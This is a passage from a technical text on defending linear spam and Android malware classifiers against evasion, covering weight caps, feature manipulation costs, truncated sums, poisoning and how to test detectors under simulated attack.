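The effect of a cap depends on the unit in which a feature is measured. If a filter measures attachment size in kilobytes, a cap of 0.5 lets each extra kilobyte change the score by up to 0.5. If a programmer later switches to megabytes and keeps the same cap, the limit becomes 1,000 times tighter, and the training program would not flag the change.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training, as many programs do, has the same effect. For a word that occurs in half of all messages, the standard deviation is 0.5, so adding the word raises the rescaled feature by 2. If weights are capped at 0.5, the score can then change by up to 1. For a word that occurs in 1% of messages, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and adding the word can change the score by about 5. The cap is in effect five times looser for the rare word, although that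 word is no harder for the spammer to add.

Demontis and colleagues assume in their derivation that all features lie between 0 and 1. Using the same cap for every feature then amounts to assuming that all features are equally hard to move across their whole range. This is reasonable for strings that are either present or absent. It is less reasonable for a keyword count that runs from 0 to 50, because once the count is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the limit on how much each added keyword can change the score is one-fiftieth of the limit for adding a string.

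Designers can also scale features deliberately to set different limits. They multiply each feature by $p_j$, the difficulty of changing it, and train with a single cap of $\tau$. A weight of $v_j$ on the rescaled feature equals a weight of $p_jv_j$ on the original, so the original weights obey $|w_j|\le\tau p_j$. In Sec-SVM, this scaling also changes the squared penalty to $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j (w_j/p_j)^2$, which discourages weight on easily changed features even below the cap.

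### Adding and removing at different prices

Adding a feature and removing it rarely take the same effort. An attacker can lower the classifier's score by removing features with positive weights or adding features with negative weights. The upper limit on the weight of a yes/no feature should therefore be $\tau$ times the effort needed to remove the feature, and the lower limit should be $-\tau$ times the effort needed to add it. Sec-SVM can use these limits directly.

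Features are usually easy to add to an Android app. An extra permission doesn't interfere with anything the app already does, and an attacker can put a web address or a system call in code that never runs, for instance after a return instruction or in a method that nothing calls. The defender can make additions harder by counting only strings in methods that the app can reach. The attacker then has to alter working code, where a new call must not overwrite values that the program still needs.

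Removing a feature from an app is harder than adding one. An attacker can hide a network address by encrypting it and having the app decrypt it at run time. To hide a system call, the attacker has to encrypt the method or class that makes it. This may introduce other suspicious calls, and a mistake can cause Android to close the app.

### Making additions useless

If attackers can add features freely, the rule sets the lower limit on feature weights to zero. The classifier is then monotone, which means adding a feature cannot lower the score, so padding an app with unused code does not help the attacker.

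The drawback is that harmless features no longer count as evidence. For example, a spam message might contain only "free" and "offer", while a legitimate message contains "free", "offer", "meeting" and "thanks". The even filter classifies both correctly, giving the spam a score of 0.8 and the legitimate message a score of −0.2. No monotone filter, linear or nonlinear, can do this, because the legitimate message contains every feature of the spam, so a filter that flags the spam must also flag the legitimate message. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how often harmless inputs contain all the features of a malicious one. This is more likely when the features are common words than when they are distinctive pieces of malicious code.

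Attackers can still evade a monotone classifier by removing features. A spammer who misspells "pills" gains as much as before, so the weights still need upper limits.

A designer could also drop every feature that an attacker can remove. Demontis and colleagues trained a version of Sec-SVM on 10,000 manifest strings alone, because their simulated attacker never removed those. Without attack, it detected significantly less malware than the version that also used strings from the code. It was not monotone, so the attacker could still benefit from adding strings. Making it monotone as well would leave this attacker with no useful edits, but both restrictions would reduce accuracy.

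### Measuring costs by paying people

Dropping a feature amounts to assuming that it takes no effort to change, and keeping it without a limit, that nobody can change it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured where features lie between these extremes. They studied digital credit, in which lenders score applicants by how they use their phones and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded phone use, including the number and timing of calls and texts.

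In some weeks the participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. The researchers had also discussed with the participants how to change each kind of behaviour, because real borrowers would work out how to do this over time.

In their model, changing behaviour $j$ by $m$ units costs $\frac{1}{2}h_jm^2$, where $h_j$ measures how hard the behaviour is to change, so each further unit costs more than the last. A person who earns $w_j$ per unit stops when the cost of the next unit reaches $w_j$, at $m = w_j/h_j$. Because costs rise, the person changes every rewarded behaviour to some extent, whereas an attacker who pays a fixed price per unit puts the whole budget into one feature.

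The online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, reports estimates of $h_j$ of 0.035 cents per squared action for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A payment of one cent per action would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only about two extra outgoing calls. The ease of changing behaviour also varied between people. In the 2020 analysis, it was 2.5 times greater for the person at the 90th percentile than for the person at the 10th.

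The ordinary decision rule came from LASSO, a linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty, fitted to behaviour in the weeks without incentives. The new rule minimises the error after people have responded to it. Apart from a penalty against overfitting, its objective is

$$\sum_i\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j\Big(x_{ij}+\frac{g_iw_j}{h_j}\Big)\Big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the right payment for person $i$, $x_{ij}$ is the person's natural behaviour and $g_i$ is the person's skill at gaming the rule. Raising a weight now also raises the amount of manipulation. The method sets no hard caps, but it shrinks the weights of behaviours that are easy to change.

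The table shows both rules for paying people who use their phones like high earners, in cents per action.

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts between 6 and 10 p.m. | 0 | −0.121 |

The weight on outgoing calls fell by 13%, and the weight on outgoing texts, which are much easier to change, fell by 73%.

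Björkegren and colleagues then paid people according to one rule or the other. Some participants saw the formula, and others knew only what the app was predicting. Across three targets (income, intelligence and overall phone activity), when participants saw the formula, the typical error was \$4.93 under the ordinary rule and \$4.31 under the new one, or 13% lower. When they did not see it, the errors were \$4.00 and \$3.80.

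These errors are large next to the average payment of about \$3. Phone use predicted two of the three targets poorly, since the three-feature rules explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence. The income comparison with the formula disclosed (\$3.87 against \$3.66) is also based on only 91 and 74 weekly observations.

The estimates changed as the researchers revised their analysis. In the 2020 version, disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, while the disclosed new rule's error was about 8% higher than the secret ordinary rule's. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) put the loss from disclosure at 17% under the ordinary rule and 6% under the new one. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) put these losses at 23% and 9.3%, with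 standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. All three versions favour the new rule, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

A rule designed to account for manipulation does worse if nobody manipulates their features. In a simulation the researchers chose to show how ordinary methods can fail, ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 on natural behaviour and almost 4,000 once people responded to it. The new rule's error was 9.2 on natural behaviour and 1.9 after people responded.

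### Committing to a smaller weight

The usual alternative is to learn the weights by retraining on manipulated data. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik argue that this still gives manipulable data too much weight, and that a decision-maker should commit in advance to relying on it less than prediction alone would justify. Their argument assumes that people differ in both their natural behaviour and their skill at gaming, and that the decision-maker can't observe the two separately. Björkegren and colleagues adopted the same assumption in their work on Kenya.

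A version of the Kenyan model with one feature shows the reasoning. Suppose the right decision for each person equals the person's natural behaviour $x$. Given a weight $w$, a person with gaming skill $g$ displays $x + gw$. Let $x$ and $g$ be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let the constant absorb the average amount of gaming. The expected squared error is then

$$(1-w)^2 + w^4.$$

The first term is the error from giving true differences too little weight, and the second is the error from rewarding skill at gaming. On unmanipulated data, the best weight is 1. But if the decision-maker uses that weight and people respond, the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the data.

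Retraining settles at the weight that best predicts the behaviour it causes. In this example, when the weight in use is $w$, the best weight for predicting from the manipulated data is $1/(1+w^2)$. The two are equal at about 0.68, where the error is 0.32. The weight that minimises the error formula is lower, about 0.59, and has an error of 0.29. Reducing the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens prediction from the current data, and it reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

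The decision-maker has to commit to the lower weight of 0.59. Once people have responded to it, a weight of about 0.74 would give the best predictions from their behaviour, so switching is tempting. If people expect the decision-maker to switch, they will game the rule more from the start.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If everyone is equally good at gaming, all scores shift by the same amount, the constant corrects for the shift, and there is no reason to reduce the weight. If people who deserve a higher payment are also better at gaming, manipulation can improve the predictions, as Björkegren and colleagues found in another simulation. The model also assumes that manipulation changes only the data, but a student who studies to pass a test may learn something.

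Spam filtering is different because spammers edit their messages to get past the filter, while legitimate senders mostly don't. Even if all spammers were equally skilled, adjusting the constant to offset their edits would also change the scores of legitimate mail. The case for smaller weights on easily changed features therefore doesn't depend on differences in skill.

### Limiting features that lose their value over time

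Past changes in malware offer another clue to which features are easy to change. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, used them to choose which weights to limit. Their method, SVM-CB (short for "custom bounds"), starts with an ordinary SVM and the date of each training app. For each feature it fits a straight line to the share of malicious apps that contain the feature each month. Multiplying the line's slope $m_j$ by the feature's weight gives

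$$\delta_j = w_jm_j,$$

which is the monthly change in the average malware score due to that feature.

A large negative $\delta_j$ can have two causes. A feature that the SVM associates with harmless apps may be becoming more common in malware. The address www.google.com, for example, had a weight of −0.44, and the share of malware containing it rose by about 4.9 percentage points a month, which lowered the average score by 0.021 each month. Alternatively, a feature that used to indicate malware, such as a call to an old encryption method, may be becoming less common in it. SVM-CB retrains with a cap on the weights of the 100 features with the most negative $\delta_j$ and no limit on the others.

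The researchers had a collection of about 117,000 harmless and 12,700 malicious apps. They trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. The ordinary SVM detected 76.4% of malware in the first test month but only 28.8% in the sixteenth. With a cap of 0.2, SVM-CB's detection rate started below 70%, then mostly stayed between 50% and 60% before dropping to 35.8% near the end. With a cap of 0.8, its detection rate fell from 69.4% to 43.2% over 22 months. At false-alarm rates of up to 5%, SVM-CB did worse than the ordinary SVM at first and overtook it around the tenth month.

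The caps may not explain the whole difference. SVM-CB's published objective has no squared penalty, and the researchers trained it by a different procedure from the ordinary SVM. Of the 20 unstable features whose original weights they list, only two had weights above 0.8, yet the version capped at 0.8 behaved quite differently from the ordinary SVM even in the first month. A fairer test would have included a classifier trained in the same way without caps.

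Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the caps by hand and that the selected features may not be the true cause of the decline. A feature can also become rarer because programmers stop using an old technology, regardless of how hard the feature is for an attacker to change. They also did not test SVM-CB against an attacker who knows the weights. SVM-CB capped only 100 of its 465,608 features, so such an attacker could change the others instead. SVM-CB may reduce how often a detector needs retraining, but it does not guarantee a minimum number of edits needed to evade detection.

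### When the costs are unknown

Demontis and colleagues suggest giving higher weights to features that are hard to manipulate, if a designer can identify them reliably. Since this may be very difficult, they consider it safer in practice to treat all features as equally robust.

The reason is that a sparse attacker looks for the designer's worst mistake. If the designer estimates a price as $\hat p_j$ and sets the cap at $\tau\hat p_j$, one unit of budget can buy a score change of up to

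$$\tau\,\max_j\frac{\hat p_j}{p_j}.$$

If the designer assumes that a single feature is ten times harder to change than it is, evasion can take a tenth of the expected effort. Underestimating the difficulty only makes the limit on that feature's weight tighter than necessary, which may reduce accuracy.

In the price-based spam filter, removing a word was assumed to cost the spammer 5. If the spammer finds that "pi11s" and "w1nner" sell just as well as the correct spellings, the true price is 1. Three misspellings then get the message through for a total of 3, while the even filter still requires four edits, for a total of 4. If a designer knows only that every price lies between 1 and 5, the worst case is that they are all 1, and equal caps are the right choice for that case.

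Rough estimates were more useful in Kenya. Björkegren and colleagues also inferred costs from hypothetical survey questions. They estimated from the answers that changing call behaviour cost only 1.4 times as much as changing text behaviour, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Their model still predicted that, with the formula disclosed, a rule for income based on the survey costs would have an error of \$3.64, compared with \$3.88 for the ordinary rule and \$3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs. The survey costs did not improve the rule for intelligence. One wrong estimate did limited damage because people spread their effort over several behaviours, but an attacker who can put every edit into the weakest features would exploit the error fully.

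A designer with partial knowledge of how hard the features are to change can divide them into a few groups instead of estimating the difficulty for each one. On Android, for example, the designer could allow larger positive weights for permissions that malware needs in order to work, and keep the same cap for everything else.

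## Attackers against whom limiting weights fails

The guarantee that an attacker needs more than $f(x)/c$ edits assumes that each edit changes a single feature by at most 1. An attacker whose edits each change several features, or change one feature by more than 1, can need far fewer. If an attacker changes every feature slightly, capping the weights can even make a classifier more vulnerable.

### Small changes to every feature

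Suppose a classifier has 100 features, each with an absolute weight of 0.5, and the attacker moves every feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. If the absolute weights instead add up to 5, as in a sparse classifier with ten weights of 0.5 and ninety zeros, the same attack lowers the score by only 0.5. If both classifiers originally gave the input a score of 3, the attack would evade only the one with equal weights.

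Both classifiers satisfy the same weight cap of 0.5, but the damage from a dense attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights. A cap tends to increase that sum by spreading weight over more features.

The edit formula is still correct here, since the 100 small changes add up to 10 units and 10 × 0.5 is 5. But it is useful only if changing the input by 10 units is difficult for the attacker, and 10 units spread over a hundred pixels of a photograph may go unnoticed.

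Whether a cap weakens a classifier depends on how the signal is spread across the features. Suppose one of 100 pixels is on average 0.8 brighter in malicious images than in harmless ones, and each of the other 99 is 0.05 brighter. The table shows how much an attacker has to change an average malicious image to move it to a boundary halfway between the two averages.

| | Equal weights | All weight on the strong pixel |
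|---|---|---|
| Total change, if the attacker concentrates it on a few pixels | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Change per pixel, if the attacker moves every pixel | 0.03 | 0.4 |

Equal weights are about seven times better against the sparse attacker and about fourteen times worse against the dense one. If all 100 pixels differed by the same amount, equal weights would be just as good as any others against the dense attacker. In the invented spam filters, the even filter is better against both attacks, because it gives the message the same score as the uneven filter but has a smaller sum of absolute weights (4.0 against 5.5). Capping weights does harm mainly when a few features provide most of the signal.

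One remedy is to choose the penalty to suit the attack. An ℓ1 penalty suits an attacker who can change every feature a little, and the octagonal penalty covers one who can also change a few features a lot. A designer can also reduce an image to black and white before classifying it. Moving every pixel by 0.1 can then change only the pixels that were within 0.1 of the threshold. Yes/no features such as Drebin's strings already have this protection, because an app either contains a string or doesn't.

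### One value without a limit

Some features have no natural maximum. In the paper on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues point out that the most convenient attack on a PDF detector that counts keywords is to insert one keyword as many times as possible. If the keyword has a weight of −0.5, four copies get a file with a score of 1.8 past the detector. If the weight is −0.01, it takes 181 copies, which a program can insert just as easily. Lowering the cap on weights raises the number of copies needed but doesn't stop the attack as long as the attacker can repeat a keyword with a negative weight.

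Clipping the feature values stops an attacker from lowering the score indefinitely by adding copies of a feature. The classifier replaces each count with the smaller of the count and a limit $u_j$, so feature $j$ cannot lower the score by more than $|w_j|u_j$. With a limit of 5 and a weight of −0.01, even a million copies lower the score by only 0.05. Dividing the clipped count by $u_j$ gives a feature between 0 and 1, and a cap on that feature's weight then limits the total amount by which the attacker can use it to lower the score.

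The classifier has to clip the counts in new files as well as in training files. Dividing each count by the largest value in the training data isn't enough, because an attacker can exceed that value. Demontis and colleagues did not let their simulated attacker exceed the training maximum, although they acknowledged there may be no such limit in practice. Their results therefore apply to a detector that clips at this maximum.

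The training maximum is also a fragile limit, since one odd file with 5,000 copies of a keyword raises it to 5,000. A designer can instead set the limit at a value that 99% of the training files stay below, or record only whether the keyword is present. With either choice, the detector can no longer tell a file with 5 copies from one with 500. Taking logarithms preserves that difference, but the attacker can still succeed by adding more copies. If the feature is the logarithm of one plus the count and has a weight of −0.5, the attack on the file that scores 1.8 takes 36 copies instead of four.

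### Discarding the extreme contributions

Clipping requires a sensible limit for every feature. In *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani analyse an alternative defence against an attacker who can replace up to $k$ feature values with any numbers. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest products, and adds up the rest. This truncated sum is not a linear function of the input.

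Suppose an input has nine features, with products of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5. Their ordinary sum is 3.2. With $k=1$, the classifier discards 1.2 and −0.5, which leaves a truncated sum of 2.5. An attacker then changes one feature so that its product falls from 0.9 to −1,000. The ordinary sum falls to about −998, but the truncated sum falls only to 1.1, because the classifier discards the −1,000 along with the 1.2.

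No other replacement of a single value would have brought it lower. In general, the attacker does best by making $k$ of the largest products hugely negative. The classifier then discards these $k$ products at the bottom and the $k$ largest remaining products at the top, which leaves the sum of the original products without the $2k$ largest. If no original product exceeds $m$ in absolute value, the truncated sum after the attack is therefore at most $2km$ below the ordinary sum before it. The paper's lemma gives a looser bound of $8km$.

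Limiting the weights still helps here because $m$ depends on them. Truncation protects against extreme values, and capping the weights keeps the ordinary contributions small, so losing $2k$ of them does little harm. With yes/no features, truncation doesn't improve the guarantee, because $k$ flips can lower the ordinary sum by at most $kc$ even without it.

Delgosha and colleagues study data in which each feature equals a class average plus normally distributed noise. If $d$ features are equally informative and their noise is independent, the truncated classifier becomes as accurate as it would be without an attacker, as long as $k$ grows more slowly than roughly $\sqrt{d}$. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends this result to other kinds of noise.

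These results describe what happens as the number of features grows without limit. For 10,000 equally informative features and an attacker who replaces one value, the published upper bound on the error is about 61%, worse than guessing, while the error without an attacker is 16%. The classifier may do much better than this bound, but a designer can't use the theorem to choose $k$ for a real detector.

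Sometimes the best defence is to drop the most informative feature, which works for the same reason as capping weights. In one of the paper's examples, one feature is stronger than the rest, which are equally strong. With a million features, it would be about ten times as strong as each of the others. A truncated classifier that uses the strong feature can tolerate roughly 100 replaced values, while one that ignores it can tolerate roughly 1,000 (both figures leave out factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$).

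Truncating a sum takes little computation, but choosing which features to drop takes a lot, according to *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024). In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) avoid that choice by keeping every feature and using adversarial training to approximate the weights that work best with the truncated sum. They prove that, for the same kind of data with independent noise, the best such classifier eventually tolerates nearly as many replaced values as any classifier could.

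Beliaev and colleagues also put truncated sums into the first layer of neural networks that classify images. Adversarial training without these sums failed to protect the networks against sparse attacks. Two earlier defences assumed that attackers keep pixel values within a fixed range, and their guarantees vanished as Beliaev and colleagues relaxed that limit.

### Edits that change several features

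A spammer can add many words to a message at once by pasting in a polite paragraph. In the even filter, a paragraph containing "meeting", "attached", "thanks" and "Tuesday" lowers the example message's score from 1.8 to −0.2. The guarantee of at least four edits is still correct if an edit means adding or removing one word, but the spammer makes all four with a single paste.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion*, distinguish attacks that alter a real file from attacks that alter a list of feature values. If one alteration of the file can change up to $m$ features, the guarantee for the number of alterations becomes

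$$K > \frac{f(x)}{mc}.$$

This is the worst case, in which all $m$ changes help the attacker. Some changes may instead hurt the attacker. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the unintended ones "side-effect features". For instance, an attacker who wants to add a particular system call to an app also has to supply valid parameters and import whatever code the call depends on. These additions may raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate the effect exactly in advance.

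Subtracting the side effects when working out the guarantee can overestimate the number of edits an attacker needs. Suppose a detector has weights between −0.1 and 0.5, and an attacker can copy pieces of code from harmless apps. Each piece contains seven new harmless strings, worth −0.7 in total, and one suspicious permission, worth +0.5. The first piece lowers the score by only 0.2, and at that rate it would take ten pieces to get an app with a score of 1.8 past the detector. But if every piece needs the same permission, only the first adds it to the app. Each later piece then lowers the score by the full 0.7, so four pieces are enough. Ignoring the side effects gives 1.8 / 0.7 ≈ 2.6, so a guarantee of at least three pieces, which is lower than the true number but safe.

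Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on a real file can succeed only if some permitted change to its feature vector would succeed. The defender's count of the features an attacker must change therefore remains valid as a minimum, but it no longer indicates how much effort the attack takes.

If the designer knows which features change together, one remedy is to limit each group as a whole:

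$$\sum_{j\in G}|w_j| \le c \quad\text{for every group } G.$$

Changing a whole group then has no more effect than changing a single capped feature. With ten features in a group, the average absolute weight can be at most $c/10$. The training problem remains convex, but moving the weights back within the limits takes more computation than comparing each weight with its own cap, especially if the groups overlap.

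Group limits work well for features that the file format links, such as a permission and the system call that requires it, but they work poorly against an attacker who copies strings from harmless apps, because any set of strings that occurs together in some harmless app is a possible group. An attacker can also merge malware with a complete harmless app. No useful limit can cover a group that large, since it would have to limit the sum of the weights of nearly all the harmless features.

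### Replacing a word with an equivalent one

When a spammer replaces "pills" with "tablets", that single edit changes two of the filter's features, because one word disappears and another appears. If "tablets" has a weight of −0.5 in the even filter, perhaps because legitimate mail often discusses tablet computers, the replacement lowers the score by 1.0. A second replacement of the same kind brings the example message's score to −0.2, so the spammer can keep the sales pitch and needs only two replacements instead of four ordinary edits.

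Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, show how this affects the attacker's costs. The usual cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, weighted by its importance $a_i$ to the attacker. Changing "money" to "cash" then costs one unit for the removal and one for the addition, if both words have an importance of 1. In their version, each feature $i$ belongs to a class $F_i$ of interchangeable features, and the cost is

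$$\sum_i\ \min_{j\in F_i,\ x'_j\neq x_j}\ a_i\,|x'_j-x_i|,$$

where the minimum covers only the features in the class that the attacker has changed, and a feature whose class has not changed adds nothing. For "money", the minimum compares its old value of 1 with the new value of "cash", which is also 1, so the removal costs nothing. The addition of "cash" costs nothing for the same reason. This formula treats replacements as free, which is generous to the spammer if "tablets" sells fewer pills than "pills" does. But a designer who ignores replacements makes the opposite mistake, and may set loose limits on words that spammers can easily avoid.

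Besides using synonyms, spammers can misspell words, such as by writing "claerance" for "clearance" or using a zero for the letter "o". Similarly, a malicious script can copy a file with the Unix command "cat" instead of "cp". A misspelling that the filter has never seen has no weight, so using it lowers the score only by the weight of the word it replaces.

Li and Vorobeychik measured how attacks affect filters that use only the most informative words. They trained four kinds of classifiers on a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, using between 5 and 1,000 words. When simulated attackers tried to evade the filters, the classifiers typically needed more words to reach their lowest error than they did without an attack. Letting the attackers replace words could raise the error further, particularly if each word had many equivalents.

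Their simplest remedy is to replace all the words in a class with a single feature, which equals 1 if the message contains any of them. Changing "pills" to "tablets" then leaves the features unchanged, and the ordinary guarantee applies again. In the experiments, this made the filter significantly harder to evade. However, the filter can no longer tell the words apart, so a legitimate message about tablet computers looks more like spam. Grouping words automatically by spelling is also risky, since "sale" and "safe" differ by only one letter.

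If the classes are unknown or incomplete, a designer can halve the cap to allow for replacements that count as two changes. This protects the filter only if training can make up for the lower weights by using more words.

### Retraining on simulated attacks

In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) propose a more general remedy. Their method trains a classifier, then simulates how an attacker would alter each malicious training example to evade it. It adds the altered examples to the training set, still labelled as malicious, and retrains. It repeats these steps until the simulation produces no new examples, which typically took 5 to 20 rounds.

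The simulated attacker can do anything the designer can program, including pasting in paragraphs and replacing words. The method also works with any training algorithm, so a designer could combine it with a cap on weights. Li and Vorobeychik prove that, if the process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the loss under the simulated attack. The method doesn't guarantee a minimum number of edits, and its protection depends on how well the simulation matches real attackers, although Li and Vorobeychik report that it tolerated errors in the model of the attacker.

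### When malicious and harmless inputs look the same

An attacker who can change every feature can, with enough edits, give a malicious input the same features as a harmless one. Any classifier that uses only those features, linear or not, must then treat the two alike. The attacker therefore needs at most as many edits as there are features in which the malicious input differs from the nearest harmless input that the classifier lets through.

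The example spam message contains "pills", "winner", "free" and "offer". Suppose a legitimate message contains "free", "offer", "meeting" and "thanks". Removing "pills" and "winner" from the spam and adding "meeting" and "thanks" makes the two messages identical, so no filter that delivers the legitimate message can require more than four edits to let the spam through. The even filter delivers the legitimate message and requires exactly four, so adjusting its weights further could not improve on that.

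An attacker can make malicious inputs indistinguishable from harmless ones without copying any particular harmless input. Suppose a filter uses twenty words, each of which occurs in 50% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, independently of the others. If spammers randomly delete each word from 60% of the spam that contains it, every word becomes as common in spam as in legitimate mail. This takes an average of six deletions per spam message, and afterwards the words can't be used to tell spam from legitimate mail.

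Delgosha and colleagues use an attack like this to prove that their limit of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ changes applies to every classifier. When $d$ equally informative features share a fixed amount of information, each one differs between the classes by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The attacker can hide that difference by replacing about one value in $\sqrt{d}$, or about $\sqrt{d}$ values in total. For 10,000 features, this is about 100 values, though their proof uses a budget of about 920 so that the attacker almost never runs out. Adding weak features therefore increases the number of changes the attacker needs, but only roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

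In the Android study, Demontis and colleagues simulated a "mimicry" attack that works in a similar way. The attacker compares how often each string occurs in malware and in harmless apps, then adds and removes strings in order of the difference. After many changes, the malware had almost the same pattern of features as the harmless apps, even though the attacker left all the original manifest strings in place. Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to the choice of features rather than to how the classifier learns its weights.

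The same applies to malware that encrypts its code and decrypts it only when it runs. A detector that reads the code without running it can't extract the strings. But an app that loads hidden code usually contains routines for doing so, and Demontis and colleagues suggest using those routines as a signal to run the app and observe its behaviour. The more general remedy is to find features that the attacker can't change without giving up the purpose of the attack.

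### What the attacker needs to know

How many extra edits an attacker needs without knowing the weights depends on how evenly the classifier spreads them.

Suppose two filters both give a spam message a score of 1.8 and have weights for the same 1,000 harmless words. In the uneven filter, one word has a weight of −2.5 and the other 999 have weights of −0.001. A spammer who knows the weights needs to add only the strong word. A spammer who adds harmless words in random order needs about 500 on average to reach the strong one. In the even filter, every harmless word has a weight of −0.05, so both spammers need 37 words.

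Evenly spread weights thus make the filter much harder to evade for a spammer who knows the weights, but much easier for one who doesn't. Lowd and Meek's comparison of maxent with naive Bayes showed a milder form of this effect. Capping the weights removes the protection of hiding a few strong features, but that protection was already unreliable because it disappears once the attacker finds one of them.

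Demontis and colleagues note that if all the weights have the same absolute value, an attacker can pick features at random and get the same effect from each. The attacker still has to know whether each feature counts as evidence of malware or of harmlessness, but can often work this out by checking which class contains the feature more often in public examples. Occasional mistakes only moderately increase the number of edits needed. If all weights are at a cap of 0.1 and the score is 1.8, an attacker who always chooses correctly needs 19 edits. If one choice in five is wrong, each edit lowers the score by an average of 0.06, so the attacker needs about 30.

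Evenly spread weights also help an attacker who trains a substitute classifier, because the substitute only has to get the signs of the weights right. An attacker who can test inputs against the real classifier can learn the signs directly, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with words. Li and Vorobeychik also cite their more general result from 2014 that if a defender can learn a type of classifier in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), an attacker who can query it can reconstruct it to any desired precision in polynomial time too.

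Restricting test messages slows an attacker who is building a substitute classifier, and keeping the training data private makes the substitute less accurate. But a designer should set the cap assuming the attacker knows the weights, and treat any benefit from secrecy as extra protection.

### Attacks on the training data

The calculation also assumes the trained weights are fixed, but a poisoning attack changes them before any editing begins. A cap still limits the size of each weight, but not its sign. Suppose a spammer plants enough mislabelled messages in the training data to change the weight of "pills" in the even filter from 0.5 to −0.5. The example message's score drops from 1.8 to 0.8 before any edits, and the spammer needs two edits instead of four.

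Poisoning can also be gradual. Li and Vorobeychik, whose own method does not cover such attacks, describe "boiling frog" attacks on systems that retrain regularly. Each batch of planted data changes the classifier too little for anyone to notice, but the changes add up. In another attack, the attacker puts misleading features into malicious training examples so that the system learns to look for them, then omits them from the real attack. A cap limits how much the classifier can rely on any one misleading feature, but an attacker can plant many. The defender has to check where training examples and their labels come from before using the scores to calculate how many edits an attack would take.

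## Testing the classifier under attack

To learn how many edits a detector can withstand, a defender has to simulate attacks of increasing size and record how much malware it still catches, because accuracy on ordinary apps does not show this. The steps below follow the test that Demontis and colleagues ran in the Android study and apply to any linear classifier with yes/no features.

1. Divide the data into a training set and a test set. Train the classifier and choose its weight limits using the training set alone.
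2. Score the harmless test inputs and set the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of them.
3. For each malicious test input, make the permitted edit that lowers the score most, then the next best, and so on until the score falls below the threshold. Record the number of edits.
4. For each number $m$, calculate the share of malicious inputs that need more than $m$ edits. This is the detection rate after $m$ edits.
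5. Repeat with other random divisions of the data and average the results.

The fixed false-alarm rate in step 2 keeps comparisons between detectors fair, because lowering a detector's threshold is enough to make it harder to evade. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.5, for example, lowering the threshold by 0.5 forces the attacker to make one more edit to every input. The attack doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, because nobody edits the harmless inputs.

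Plotting the whole curve shows differences that an average does not. Suppose we test two detectors on the same ten malicious apps. To get past detector A, the apps need 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 edits. Detector B misses one app even without edits, and the others need 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average is 3.9 edits for both.

| Edits | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|
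| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 70% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |

An attacker who can make two edits gets six of the ten apps past detector A but only one past detector B. With five edits, the two detectors do equally badly.

Small test sets make such curves unreliable. With 100 malicious inputs, a measured detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points with 3,000 inputs.

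### The Android experiment

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps in their Android study. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did.

In each of ten runs, the researchers drew 30,000 apps at random for training and another 30,000 for simulated attackers to train a substitute detector. They tested on the remaining 67,000 or so, of which about 3,000 were malicious. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore meant roughly 640 false alarms per run.

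The features were 10,000 strings, about 7,000 from the apps' code and the rest from their manifests. One simulated attacker could only add strings, and another could also remove them, but only from the code.

Without attacks, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM. But when the attacker knew the weights, reducing the detection rate to 60% took two edits for the ordinary SVM and fifteen for Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, but fifteen edits are only 7.5 times as many as two.

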